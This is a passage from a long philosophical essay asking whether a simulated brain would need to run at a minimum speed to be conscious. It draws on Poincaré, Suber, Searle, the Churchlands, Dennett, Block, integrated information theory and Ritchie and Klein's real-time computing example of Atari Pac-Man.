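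Leibniz's example shifts all of history in time without changing its pace, but similar reasoning seems to apply to pace. God would have had no more reason to make every event take 1,000 times as long than to choose the present pace. However, the order of events does not determine how long they last. Breakfast comes before lunch however long the morning is, so a relational view of time also needs an account of how duration is measured.

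In *The Measure of Time*, first published in French in 1898, the mathematician Henri Poincaré (1913) argued that we have no direct intuition that two stretches of time are equal. We assume that a pendulum's beats are equal, but heat and air pressure affect them, so we correct the pendulum by the Earth's rotation. Then astronomers find that the moon seems to be speeding up, and many conclude that the tides are slowing the Earth's rotation, so that "our watch, which is the earth, is going slow". Poincaré thought that astronomers really define time so that the equations of mechanics are as simple as possible. He concluded that no way of measuring time is truer than another, but some are more convenient.

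On this view, we could even use a simulated brain as our standard clock, though Poincaré would presumably have called it very inconvenient, but not wrong. The human-scale model described earlier seems to run more slowly when its neurons fire more often. Measured by this clock, the planets would speed up whenever the brain became more active, and the law of gravitation would need a correction that depended on the brain's activity.

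### Slowing the whole universe

Poincaré wrote in *L'espace et le temps* that if all phenomena and all clocks slowed in the same way, we would not notice. The slowdown need not be steady, as long as it follows the same law for every kind of phenomenon and every clock. Time dilation resembles such a slowdown limited to one ship. Nothing on board reveals it, but the ship's clocks no longer match clocks elsewhere.

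Slowing everything equally is harder than it sounds. The Net Advance of Physics, a website hosted by MIT, criticises Poincaré's similar claim that nobody would notice if everything in the universe grew larger overnight. A sphere twice as wide weighs eight times as much in the same gravitational field, so people who woke up larger would feel the change in their weight unless the constants of nature had changed too. Similarly, if our bodies ran 1,000 times slower but gravity stayed the same, a dropped cup would seem to hit the floor instantly.

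To avoid this, the constants have to change together. Suppose all sizes and masses stay the same and every process takes 1,000 times as long. Light must then travel at a thousandth of its old speed. Acceleration is distance divided by time squared, so the gravitational constant has to fall to a millionth of its old value. Planck's constant falls to a thousandth, and electrical forces to a millionth. With these changes, the cup takes as many heartbeats to fall as it did before, and no experiment could detect the slowdown.

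If everything in the universe slowed down by the same factor, a follower of Leibniz would say that nothing had changed except the units we use to describe it. A follower of Newton could insist that everything really had become slower, though nobody could ever find out. Physicists don't need this extra fact to explain anything, which favours Leibniz's view but doesn't strictly prove that there is no such fact.

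Slowing one computer, unlike slowing the whole universe, has a measurable effect. A heart that beats 70 times a minute beats about 100,800 times while the Earth turns once. If the whole universe slowed down, the Earth would slow with the heart, and the count would stay the same. In a simulation with a slowdown factor of 1,000, the simulated heart beats only about 101 times while the real Earth turns once. This count doesn't depend on which clock we choose as the standard. So even someone who thinks that time consists only of relations between events has to accept that the simulation is slow compared with its surroundings. They could still believe in a speed threshold for consciousness, but it would have to be a limit on the ratio between the simulation's speed and the speed of some process outside it.

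## Would a minimum speed for consciousness require a hidden clock?

Anyone who believes that a simulated mind must run at a minimum speed to be conscious has to say which process outside the simulation sets the standard. This suggests an argument against a minimum speed, since it would require a hidden clock outside the simulation, and it is hard to believe that anyone's consciousness could depend on one.

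A minimum speed for consciousness would need a time scale from outside the program, so that part of the argument is correct. But physics has many time scales that don't come from clocks, so this doesn't rule out a minimum speed. The bigger difficulty is finding a reason to believe in one, since a simulated person would say and do the same things above and below it.

### The argument in steps

Suppose two identical computers run the same program from the same starting state, and an engineer makes one of them wait after every step, so that it runs 10,000 times slower. The argument then goes like this:

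1. Both computers pass through the same states in the same order, and each state causes the next in the same way.
2. Suppose that only the faster run is conscious.
3. The runs differ only in how quickly the states follow one another, so consciousness must depend on that rate.
4. A rate compares two processes. A rate in steps per second, for example, compares the steps with the ticks of a clock.
5. The second process can't be in the simulation, because the ratios between simulated processes are the same in both runs.
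6. So whether the simulated person is conscious depends on a process outside the simulation.

The philosopher Peter Suber (1989) raised the same problem in *Mind and Baud Rate*. "Baud rate" was his term for the speed at which the parts of a system exchange information. He imagined someone turning a knob to slow the electricity and chemical reactions in a brain. If the mind switched off at some point, he asked, would that critical speed be another fundamental constant of nature, or would it depend on something physical in the brain, such as the distance between the parts that exchange signals?

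Speed can also matter to minds without implying a minimum speed for consciousness. Suber recalls a casual remark by the writer Douglas Hofstadter that neurons exchange information much faster within one brain than with neurons in somebody else's, which they can reach only through speech and behaviour. Perhaps this difference in speed makes two people separate minds. But if both people are in the same simulation, a slow computer slows their thoughts and their conversation equally, so they remain as distinct as before. A minimum speed for consciousness would have to depend on a comparison that changes when the whole simulation slows down.

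### What could the speed be compared with?

The hardware is one candidate for the hidden clock. The most common kind of computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, typically every 64 milliseconds. A computer that takes 0.1 milliseconds per step completes 640 steps between rewrites, while one that takes a second per step rewrites every bit about 16 times during each step.

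This is a physical difference between a fast run and a slow one, but it is hard to see why it should matter to the simulated person, because the rewriting only keeps the bits as they were. Some kinds of memory don't need rewriting, so if it did matter, a person might have a minimum speed on one computer and none on another, even though both ran the same program.

Suber's suggestion about distance might lead to a more general rule that a machine must run nearly as fast as signals can cross it. People who think slow minds can't be conscious presumably don't want this rule, because a slower machine could pass when a faster one fails. A clockwork computer the size of the solar system, working as fast as it could, might pass even if each step took hours. A laptop that paused for a second after each step would fail, though it would be thousands of times faster.

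The comparison could instead be with a physical field. An electromagnetic signal travels 30 kilometres during a step of 0.1 ms and about 300,000 kilometres during a step of one second. This would matter only if a field helped produce consciousness, as a few theories hold.

The last candidate is a psychophysical law, which is a law of nature that links matter to experience. Such a law could determine which physical processes come with experiences, and it could include a fixed length of time.

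### A law with 100 milliseconds in it

Suppose it were a law that a system has an experience only if it combines the relevant information within 100 ms of proper time. If a living brain takes 50 ms to combine the sight and smell of a cup of coffee, it satisfies the law.

A simulation of that brain would satisfy the law only up to a slowdown factor of 2, at which the process takes exactly 100 ms. At a factor of 32, the highest for the mouse-cortex simulation, the process would take 1.6 seconds. At 10,000 it would take 500 seconds (over eight minutes), and the law would imply that the simulated person does not experience the coffee.

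The person would still say that it smelled good. If a simulated neuroscientist attached simulated electrodes to the person's head, they would measure the process as taking 50 ms, because their instruments also run on simulated time. A neuroscientist who knew the law would conclude that the person was conscious and, by the same reasoning, that they were conscious too. But the law implies that neither of them would be conscious.

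The engineers outside could see that the process took 500 seconds, but they couldn't find out whether an experience was missing by asking the simulated person, who would give the same answers at any speed. The law could still be true even though nobody could test it this way.

### Time scales without clocks

The hidden-clock argument goes wrong at its fourth step, because a minimum speed does not always come from a comparison with a second process. A puck sliding without friction up a ramp one metre high gets over the top only if it starts at more than about 4.4 metres per second. Gravity and the height of the ramp set this minimum, and nothing has to time the puck. Similarly, a law could require a process to finish within 100 ms without any device that counts milliseconds. In relativity, a certain amount of proper time passes for a computer whether or not there is a clock beside it.

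However, it is unclear where a figure like 100 ms would come from. Eyring's formula for reaction rates, described earlier, gives a time scale for chemistry at body temperature of about 0.15 trillionths of a second, which is 650 billion times too short. Energy barriers can make reactions much slower. With a barrier of about 70 kJ/mol, a molecule takes 100 ms to react on average, so proteins in a brain could provide a time scale of this length. But computer chips don't contain those proteins, so if the law depended on them, an ordinary computer would not be conscious at any speed.

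If the law were not about any particular material, 100 ms would have to be a new constant of nature. If it did not change along with the other constants in the undetectable thousandfold slowdown of the universe described earlier, everyone would lose consciousness but go on talking as before.

In one of Suber's two comparisons, an inflated balloon shrinks when someone cools the air inside it, because the molecules move more slowly and push less hard on the rubber. Their speed matters only because the air outside still pushes as hard as before. If the molecules outside also slowed down, and the rubber weakened to match, the balloon would keep its size.

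Suber's other comparison is with a book, whose words might create an imaginary world however slowly someone reads them. A person who read one word a year would lose track of the story, but he points out that this might show only what pace suits human brains. A slower brain might enjoy the book at that speed. If a mind is like a balloon, a defender of thresholds should be able to say what corresponds to the air outside the balloon.

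### The luminous room

Much of the debate about slow minds grew out of the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers to written questions are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

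The man following a rule book in Searle's Chinese room would be extraordinarily slow. Suber thought this gave the example much of its appeal, since few people would expect to find intelligence in something that worked at that pace. If speed is irrelevant, the example misleads us by slowing the process down.

*Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) answers Searle with a story about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the story, a critic tests this by waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic decides that electromagnetic waves can't be light.

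The critic is wrong because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light, which oscillates about 500 trillion times per second. If the man waves the magnet once a second, the waves are about 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the moon. The Churchlands say that Maxwell could correctly insist that the room is full of light, although it is too weak and its wavelength too long for human eyes.

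The slowly moving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are invisible because the pigments in human eyes respond only to a narrow range of frequencies. The magnet would have to move about 10¹⁵ times faster to light up the room, and that minimum speed depends on human eyes as well as on the waves. If minds are similar, a very slow mind would still be a real mind, but people would have trouble recognising it.

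The Churchlands also held a similar view about slow brains. Searle had imagined a gymnasium full of people who do the work of a neural network. The Churchlands calculated that a faithful copy of a human brain, with one person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If each child took a second to deliver a signal that takes a millisecond in a brain, the system would run about 1,000 times slower than a brain. They thought we should still assume by default that it would think, given the right inputs, though there was no guarantee because their theory of how brains work might be wrong.

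The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the man and his rule book in the Chinese room did not understand Chinese. They based this on their doubt that brains work by following rules for symbols, not on the room's slowness. According to them, Searle also thought speed was irrelevant and insisted that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

### Searle's answer

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replied to the luminous room argument in the same issue of *Scientific American*. He said the comparison with light fails because electromagnetic waves are physical causes, whereas symbols, considered just as symbols, have no physical powers except to bring about the next step when a machine runs the program.

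Searle then argued that the Churchlands could mean either the abstract program or the physical machine running it. An abstract program has no physical effects, so it has nothing in common with a magnet. The machine produces heat and noise, and might conceivably produce consciousness too. But "strong AI", his name for the view that the right program is enough for a mind, treats the machine's physical features as irrelevant.

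Anyone who believes in a speed threshold also faces this choice. A program in the abstract has no speed, so if a program produces consciousness only when a machine runs it fast enough, consciousness depends partly on a physical feature of the machine. Someone who accepts this has given up strong AI as Searle defines it.

But Searle leaves out a position between these two. A functionalist can say that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes in a running machine, which a program written on paper lacks, but doesn't depend on how long each cause takes to have its effect.

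### Dennett's slow twin and Block's slow creatures

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is sometimes hard to place in this debate because he argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that intelligence requires speed, but not any particular speed. He imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. For this reason, Dennett wrote, we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one that.

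Dennett argued that speed matters in relation to the surroundings, and he denied that speed above some critical level has a mysterious effect of its own. If the important events in the universe happened 100 times more slowly, an intelligent being could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. But it would be "worse than moronic" if it then came to our universe.

Dennett therefore explicitly compares the machine's speed with the speed of events around it. A simulated brain in a simulated room keeps pace with its surroundings however slowly the simulation runs.

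Dennett was also writing mainly about intelligence and the control of behaviour, and he put off a full discussion of consciousness. He thought silicon might be too slow for human-like behaviour in the real world, but that would not show that a slower machine had no experiences. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the 1980s. Supercomputers have since passed that rate, though Dennett warned that the estimate might be much too low.

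Searle objected that keeping up with the world has nothing to do with having a mind. Dennett quotes him as saying that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and that a robot could cope perfectly well and still be a zombie, with no mental states. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle complained that Dennett had treated an argument about meaning as if it were about consciousness. He also accused Dennett of assuming that anything that behaves as if it has mental states must have them. If Searle is right, a machine's failure to keep up with the world doesn't show that it is unconscious.

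In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block had made the same charge against an objection about slowness. He imagined a billion people in China, connected by radio, who together do the work of one person's brain for an hour. Each person follows a simple instruction, and the whole system controls an artificial body. Functionalists seem committed to saying that the system has experiences, which Block found hard to believe.

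Block rejected the objection that the system would be too slow to count because nobody could hold a conversation or play bridge with it. He replied that we could meet intelligent creatures who seemed almost motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films. The films would show them talking to one another, perhaps about how they can understand humans only by slowing down films of us. He thought it was "crudely behavioristic" to treat the time scale as important, because doing so judges a mind by how easily we can interact with it. He added that, if necessary, he could imagine a version of the system that ran at normal speed, even if the laws of nature ruled it out.

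A defender of a minimum speed can say that Block's creatures talk and reason but feel nothing, so the example doesn't prove that slow minds can be conscious. But the defender must then deny experience to an entire species because its members live more slowly than we do. The creatures might equally wonder whether humans live too fast to be conscious, and the defender would need a reason to favour our pace over theirs.

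Campero and colleagues point out that Block's story about China could be read as showing that nothing engineered for computing could be conscious, or only that a computer's parts need the right spacing and timing for it to be conscious. Block's answer to the objection about slowness suggests that, at least in 1978, he did not have timing in mind.

### What theories of consciousness imply

Several theories of what makes a brain conscious involve timing, but that doesn't mean they require a minimum speed.

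According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced the theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a version in which activity spreads between distant brain areas and suddenly begins to sustain itself. They call this ignition, and it typically happens a few tenths of a second after a person sees or hears something.

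Whether activity sustains itself depends partly on whether signals return before it has died away. In a highly simplified model, the strength of the activity after one round trip is:

new strength = old strength × gain × exp(−delay ÷ decay time)

Suppose the gain, which measures how much the brain amplifies the signal, is 2. If a round trip takes 10 ms and the decay time is 20 ms, the activity grows by about 21 per cent on each trip. If the round trip took 10 seconds and the decay time stayed at 20 ms, almost nothing would remain. But a slow computer stretches the round trip and the decay time by the same factor, so a 10-second round trip comes with a 20-second decay time, and the activity still grows by about 21 per cent.

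A slow simulation of a global workspace would ignite in the same way, only later in real time. Suber suggested that if minds need fast signals, their size must be limited, because signals take longer to cross a larger system. The workspace model supports this if the time activity takes to decay is fixed, but the limit disappears if activity also fades more slowly in the larger system.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, explain that integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a system. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure would disappear if someone cut the system at its weakest link. According to the theory, a system with higher Φ is more conscious.

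The theory also has to determine how long an experience lasts. Tononi and Koch say that each human experience covers about 100 ms, and that we don't have faster or slower experiences at the same time. Under the theory, the right time scale for a system is the interval over which its causes and effects are most integrated. The 100 ms figure therefore describes human brains and is not a requirement for every conscious system.

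If every process in a physical brain slowed by a factor of 1,000, the most integrated interval would seem to stretch from 100 ms to 100 seconds. Φ depends on how the system's present state affects the probabilities of its past and future states, and these probabilities would be the same over intervals 1,000 times as long. The slowed brain should be just as conscious as before. So a theory can give time an important role without comparing the brain's speed to anything outside the brain.

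Yet Tononi and Koch also claim that an ordinary digital computer would experience next to nothing, even while faithfully simulating a human brain. Their reason is unrelated to speed: under integrated information theory, only the computer's physical connections count, not those between simulated neurons. Campero and colleagues explain that Φ stays low however one describes the computer, because parts such as the central processor, which handles instructions one at a time, stand between the simulated causes and their effects.

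They illustrate this with three small systems, each with three units that can be on or off. All three count to eight and go through the same cycle of overall states, but their units are connected in different ways. One system has a high Φ, another has a lower Φ, and the third doesn't form a single integrated system. These differences come from the wiring, so if the theory is right, running a brain simulation faster would not help make it conscious.

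Electromagnetic field theories, including one of the best-known versions, defended by the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden, hold that consciousness depends on the field that the brain's electrical activity produces. If such a theory is right, a brain simulation on an ordinary computer is unlikely to be conscious at any speed, because the simulated field is only a set of numbers and the real field around the chips looks nothing like a brain's.

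Speed might matter for a machine that reproduces the brain's voltages in the same places but changes them 1,000 times more slowly. Its electric field could have the same pattern and strength as the brain's, but its currents, and therefore its magnetic field, would be 1,000 times weaker. If consciousness needed a magnetic field of a certain strength, the machine could be too slow to be conscious. This minimum speed would follow from the laws of electromagnetism and wouldn't require a clock.

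Someone who holds a field theory of consciousness would need a reason to think the magnetic field's strength mattered. Campero and colleagues describe these theories' objection to digital consciousness as being about the field's topology, which is roughly how its regions connect. Slowing the machine down need not change the electric field's topology.

### Turning down the speed gradually

A thought experiment like Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons can show what a speed threshold would be like for the person who crossed it. Suppose a simulated woman spends 20 minutes drinking a cup of coffee. The simulation starts at the speed of a living brain, and engineers halve its speed after each simulated minute. The last minute runs 524,288 times slower than real time and takes almost a year to compute, and all 20 minutes take about two years.

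She goes through the same states as she would have if the engineers had never changed the computer's speed. She praises the coffee in the first minute and again in the last. If the computer crosses a minimum speed for consciousness in between, her experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

Under the law that sets a 100 ms limit, her experience vanishes suddenly. The crucial process takes 50 ms in the first minute, 100 ms in the second and 200 ms in the third, so she loses consciousness after two minutes and drinks the rest of her coffee without tasting it. With finer control of the speed, the engineers could give her a full experience when the process took 99.9 ms and none when it took 100.1 ms.

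Many natural processes end suddenly, and Suber compares a mind that switches off below a certain speed to an engine that chokes and dies. An engine stalls because its load and friction don't shrink along with its power, and a similar imbalance puts out a cooled flame. Slowing a simulated brain creates no such imbalance, because all its processes slow by the same proportion.

Suber's alternative is that experience fades gradually, like a light bulb that gets steadily dimmer. If so, at some point the woman tastes the coffee only faintly but still calls it delicious, and she is as wrong about her own experience as Chalmers's Joe. If the engineers then return the computer to full speed, she will remember 20 minutes of equally good coffee.

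Both outcomes are hard to believe, which gives some support to the view that her experience would not change. Suber described this possibility too, in a note he added in 2000. If a mind can't notice the delays in its own workings, even in principle, then turning down the speed might slow it without making it any less sharp.

Unlike neuron replacement, this procedure never changes the parts of the brain, so nobody can object that the new parts lack something the old ones had. But it applies only if the simulation is conscious at the start, and someone who doubts that will not think there is any consciousness to lose.

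### What a defender of thresholds can reply

The simplest reply is that the woman's reports are not evidence that she tasted anything, because the program would produce them either way. This is fair, and it resembles Schwitzgebel's objection to Chalmers. The argument from gradual slowing has to rely on the claim that a rational person could not plausibly be so wrong about what they are feeling.

A defender can also point out that every creature we know to be conscious has a brain that runs at roughly human speed. But we have never observed a mind that runs 1,000 times slower, so we can't tell from experience whether such a mind is possible or whether there is a threshold. What we know about human brains is equally consistent with a law that requires integration within 100 ms and a law that requires only the right ratios between processes. The second kind of law is simpler because it doesn't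 need an extra constant. This is a fairly modest reason to prefer it, since nobody knows the true laws of consciousness.

Another possibility is that consciousness depends on the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025) reports Block's recent argument that many theories of consciousness neglect this possibility. If consciousness does depend on these processes, they might supply the missing time scale, since each takes a certain time at body temperature. However, an ordinary computer doesn't contain them at any speed, so this wouldn't explain why a simulation's speed should matter.

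Finally, a defender of a minimum speed can accept functionalism and count timing as part of the organisation that consciousness requires. Timing could be relative, meaning that a signal arrives while it can still affect a neighbouring neuron, or absolute, meaning that it arrives within a fixed number of real milliseconds. Relative timing stays the same at any slowdown factor, so only absolute timing gives a speed threshold. The defender then has to explain what absolute timing contributes to a mind that relative timing doesn't. Perhaps the best argument is that brains evolved to deal with a world that has its own pace, where a creature that takes 500 seconds to notice a falling branch would notice it too late to avoid it.

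## Must a conscious system keep time with its surroundings?

If brains evolved to deal with a world that keeps changing while they process it, perhaps keeping up with those changes is part of having a mind. In that case, a simulation that runs 1,000 times slower than real time might not have one.

The fact that brains have to react in time is not enough to show that slow minds are impossible. A slow simulation can't keep up with the real world, but it can keep up with a simulated world that slows down with it, and a system that reacts too late may still be conscious.

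### The argument from real time

In 1995, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that computational theories of the mind leave out time. They preferred dynamical systems theory, which uses equations to describe how a system's quantities change continuously. On this approach, thinking is more like the swing of a pendulum than a calculation with separate steps.

A Turing machine's steps have an order but no duration. Weiskopf explains in *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2004) that it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in state 209, or what state it was in between times 54 and 55. Van Gelder and Port objected that real cognitive processes "always unfold in real time".

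Weiskopf finds two claims in this objection. One is that a person enters a new mental state at practically every instant. Van Gelder and Port gave the example of tennis, which they thought requires mental states as rich and subtly varied as the events on the court. Weiskopf replies that players only need to tell events apart well enough to hit the ball. In a fraction of a second, chemicals drift a little way between neurons and muscle fibres shorten imperceptibly, but it doesn't follow that any thought has changed.

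The other claim is that a mind's success depends on its timing. Weiskopf agrees, but he thinks a computational theory can include how long the brain takes to perform each basic operation. Critics object that theorists can pick whatever times fit their data. Weiskopf replies that researchers could check these times against other experiments and measurements of neurons, and that a leading dynamical model of decision-making also contains an adjustable time of this kind.

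Weiskopf also describes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's view that durations belong to particular mental events, not to kinds of mental event. On this view, even if everyone always took equally long to divide 256 by 16 in their heads, taking that long would not be part of what it is to divide 256 by 16. This is plausible for arithmetic but less obvious for a toothache, and Weiskopf was writing about cognition, so his reply does not settle whether an experience could occur at any speed.

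Speed can change what a nervous system does. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At low rates, they could keep the fingers either in step or exactly out of step, but above a certain rate they suddenly favoured one pattern. Suppose the change comes at two wags per second. For a simulated person wagging at that rate with a slowdown factor of 1,000, each wag would take 500 seconds of wall time. The change would still happen, because the metronome and the muscles would have slowed down along with the nerves.

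### Pac-Man and the television

In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein answer van Gelder and Port differently. They argue that computation doesn't always leave out time, because some computing tasks include deadlines.

Their main example is the Atari 2600 version of the video game *Pac-Man*. This early home console had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to update the picture while the television was drawing it. The television's beam drew the picture line by line, starting a new line every 63.6 microseconds (millionths of a second). The Atari's processor ticked only about 76 times in that period.

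Engineers had designed the Atari's graphics chip to draw mazes with matching left and right halves. Once Pac-Man had eaten some wafers on one side, the halves no longer matched. The program therefore had to load the left half before the beam began the line, then replace it with the right half just before the beam reached the middle. Replacing it too late would put the wrong wafers on the right, and replacing it too early would put them on the left. Even with the right data, the program could produce the wrong picture if its timing was off. The tight schedule also explains why the Atari's wafers are rectangles instead of round like those in the original arcade game.

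Engineers call this real-time computing, and they classify deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. Missing a hard deadline means total failure. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, but the system can tolerate an occasional miss. A result that misses a soft deadline gradually loses value. Ritchie and Klein emphasise that real-time computing requires accurate timing, which is different from speed, since a result can also come too early.

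Ritchie and Klein argue that knowing when something should happen doesn't explain how a machine reliably makes it happen then. This is their reply to the objection that the right time is just another piece of information for the program to calculate, so the computation itself is still timeless. They suggest that van Gelder and Port's point about real time could support a view of the brain as a computer with deadlines set by the body and the world.

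Suppose somebody simulates the Atari and the television together, 1,000 times slower than real time. The simulated beam takes 63.6 milliseconds to draw a line, but the simulated processor still ticks about 76 times per line. The program still replaces the left half of the maze when the beam is just short of the middle, so every wafer appears in the right place. A human player would have trouble playing, because a ghost that normally crosses the maze in 3 seconds would take 50 minutes.

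Ritchie and Klein say that a system's deadlines depend partly on the things it interacts with. If those things slow down as much as the system does, it can still meet its deadlines.

### From deadlines to consciousness

Ritchie and Klein's argument is about explanation. They claim that nobody can explain how the Atari plays *Pac-Man* without mentioning timing. To conclude that a slow simulated mind would be unconscious, one would need two further premises:

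1. Being conscious depends on meeting certain deadlines.
2. Those deadlines stay the same when the whole simulation slows down.

People often react too late without losing consciousness. A beginner at tennis who swings too late still sees the ball go past. Dreams also suggest that consciousness doesn't depend on keeping up with the outside world. Someone who dreams about a tennis match isn't responding to anything in the bedroom, but there is something it is like to have the dream. Dreams don't prove that a slow brain could be conscious, because a dreaming brain still runs at roughly its usual speed.

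The important deadlines might instead be inside the brain, where signals about a ball's colour and movement might have to arrive close together. But a slow simulation still meets these deadlines, so the second premise would be false unless a law like the one discussed earlier also set a limit in real milliseconds.

Brains evolved their organisation to meet real deadlines, but that doesn't mean this organisation stops producing consciousness when the deadlines no longer apply. Weiskopf describes an argument by Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that the slowness of neurons limits how complicated a quick response can be. If each neuron takes 5 ms to pass on a signal, a 200 ms response has time for a chain of only about 40 neurons, which may explain why brains do so much work in parallel. A slow simulation would have the same parallel organisation and the same chain of 40 neurons,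 even if the response took 200 seconds.

### Catching a ball

Suppose somebody throws a ball to a simulated man. The ball is in the air for 0.5 seconds, and he needs 0.2 seconds to see it and begin to move his hand. The simulation runs 1,000 times slower than real time.

If the ball is real, the man needs a camera and a robotic arm. His response takes 200 seconds of wall time, so the arm starts to move 199.5 seconds after the ball has landed. For him, the flight lasts half a millisecond, or five steps of 0.1 ms, and he probably sees at most a faint flicker.

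If the ball is part of the simulation, its flight takes 500 seconds of wall time. The man starts to move after 200 seconds, which leaves 300 seconds for his hand to reach the ball. That is 0.3 seconds of simulated time, the same as at full speed, so he can catch it.

The same comparison works for other tasks. All the times in this table are wall times at a slowdown factor of 1,000.

| Task | Time available | Time needed | Result |
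|---|---|---|---|
| Get a signal to a simulated neuron before its earlier inputs leak away | About 10 seconds | 1 second | In time |
| Start to move before a simulated ball lands | 500 seconds | 200 seconds | In time |
| Start to move before a real ball lands | 0.5 seconds | 200 seconds | Too late |
| Answer a real friend who will wait 10 seconds | 10 seconds | About 17 minutes | Too late |
| Write a 10-minute reply to a real letter within a week | 168 hours | About 167 hours | Just in time |

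In a closed simulation, which receives nothing from outside, each simulated process still happens in time for the others that depend on it. The simulation is too slow to keep up with fast events in the real world, but nothing in it responds to those events anyway. Its only real time limit is the life of the hardware. At this slowdown factor, an 80-year life would take 80,000 years, so engineers would have to keep moving the simulation to new machines.

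The table also shows why keeping up with the real world would be a strange requirement for consciousness. To begin moving before the real ball landed, the man would need a slowdown factor below 2.5. For a balloon that took 5 seconds to reach the floor, any factor below 25 would be enough. If he had to keep pace with the things around him to be conscious, he might be conscious in a room of balloons but not on a tennis court.

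A critic may say that simulated balls don't count, because nothing really flies through the air. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, considers a similar case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Some people say that a simulated rainstorm would feel wet to somebody in the simulation. Seth objects that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is what they need to prove. He is right, and the simulated catch doesn't prove that the man is conscious either. But this objection, like the earlier doubt about simulated fires, applies equally to a simulation that runs at full speed.

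### Living brains and physical time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that brains depend on physical time in a way that programs don't. He points out that an algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, while a living cell must continually maintain itself or it will decay.

Engineers could stop a simulation for a year and find every simulated neuron exactly as they had left it, provided the memory was intact. Real neurons at body temperature start to die within minutes without oxygen. Seth cites evidence that some neurons fire spikes to prevent harmful chemicals from building up, so their signals may also be part of their upkeep. He argues that we therefore can't separate what a brain does from what it is made of in the way that we can separate a program from the computer running it.

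Seth favours biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious. He admits that he has no decisive argument for it and that most researchers don't share it.

Even if Seth is right, his argument doesn't imply a minimum speed. A cell survives if it repairs itself as fast as it decays. Neurons without oxygen die because their repairs stop while the decay continues. If repair and decay slowed by the same factor, as they would in one of Dyson's slow creatures, the cell could survive. Seth's view, like any that requires living cells, counts equally against fast and slow simulations.

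In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's 2025 article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. One of these properties, dependence on physical time, does not seem to be unique to them. Seth describes the governor of a steam engine, which has two heavy balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. The governor works in continuous physical time, but it is not alive and presumably not conscious.

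Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru also think a brain's physical make-up is essential to consciousness, but they still think brains compute. They call their view biological computationalism. Milinkovic (2026), in *Biological computation*, explains that brains combine separate events, such as spikes, with continuously changing processes. Closer To Truth's summary, *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, adds that a brain's computations at different scales are inseparable from one another and from the matter that carries them out, which helps the brain use energy efficiently.

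If the theory is right, a conscious machine needs the right kind of physical system as well as the right program. *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, a Neuroscience News article on the theory, says only that digital AI may not recreate the kind of computation that gives rise to experience.

But none of these features requires a particular speed. A device could have spikes, continuous voltages and inseparable scales and still run 1,000 times slower than a brain, if all its parts slowed down together. A minimum speed would apply only if the right materials couldn't work any slower.

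### Does timing rule out digital consciousness?

Aru also helped to write the survey of objections to digital consciousness by Campero and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about how good the objections are. They sort them into three degrees of force:

- **Degree 1:** consciousness depends on something besides computational structure, but a digital computer might still be conscious.
- **Degree 2:** a digital computer would have great difficulty achieving the right structure.
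- **Degree 3:** a digital computer cannot possibly have the right structure.

Campero and colleagues assign the lowest degree to the objection from physical time and the highest to the objection that consciousness requires analogue processing. They think a richer idea of computation could include timing, and a digital computer could meet a timing requirement, as the Atari met the television's deadlines.

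In *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, Petters and Jung (2024) list real time among seven features that one could add to a Turing machine. None of these would let it compute a function that an ordinary Turing machine can't. But Petters and Jung argue that each would allow for processes the basic model can't represent, and that theories of the mind need such processes. They compare the basic model to bricks, which may all be equivalent for building purposes without making all houses equivalent.

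Interaction is another feature on their list. They contrast a model that receives a fixed series of inputs with one whose actions affect what it receives next. The simulated man is interactive even when he runs slowly, because he sees a different part of the room when he turns his head, and what he sees affects where he looks next.

A richer idea of computation allows for digital minds, but it would exclude slow ones if it required signals to arrive within a fixed number of real milliseconds. Campero and colleagues' classification leaves open whether the timing that matters is absolute, as in this case, or relative, so it supports neither side of the argument about speed.

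### Continuity and speed

A process can be continuous at any speed, though critics of digital consciousness often mention continuity and timing together. Campero and colleagues cite the philosopher Corey Maley, who thinks that an analogue device represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that changes along with it. In a mercury thermometer, for example, the column gets longer as the temperature rises, while a digital thermometer represents the temperature by a string of digits.

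A simple electrical circuit can act as an analogue model of a neuron's leaking membrane. A capacitor, which stores charge, loses it through a resistor, and the voltage V obeys this equation:

dV/dt = −V ÷ (R × C)

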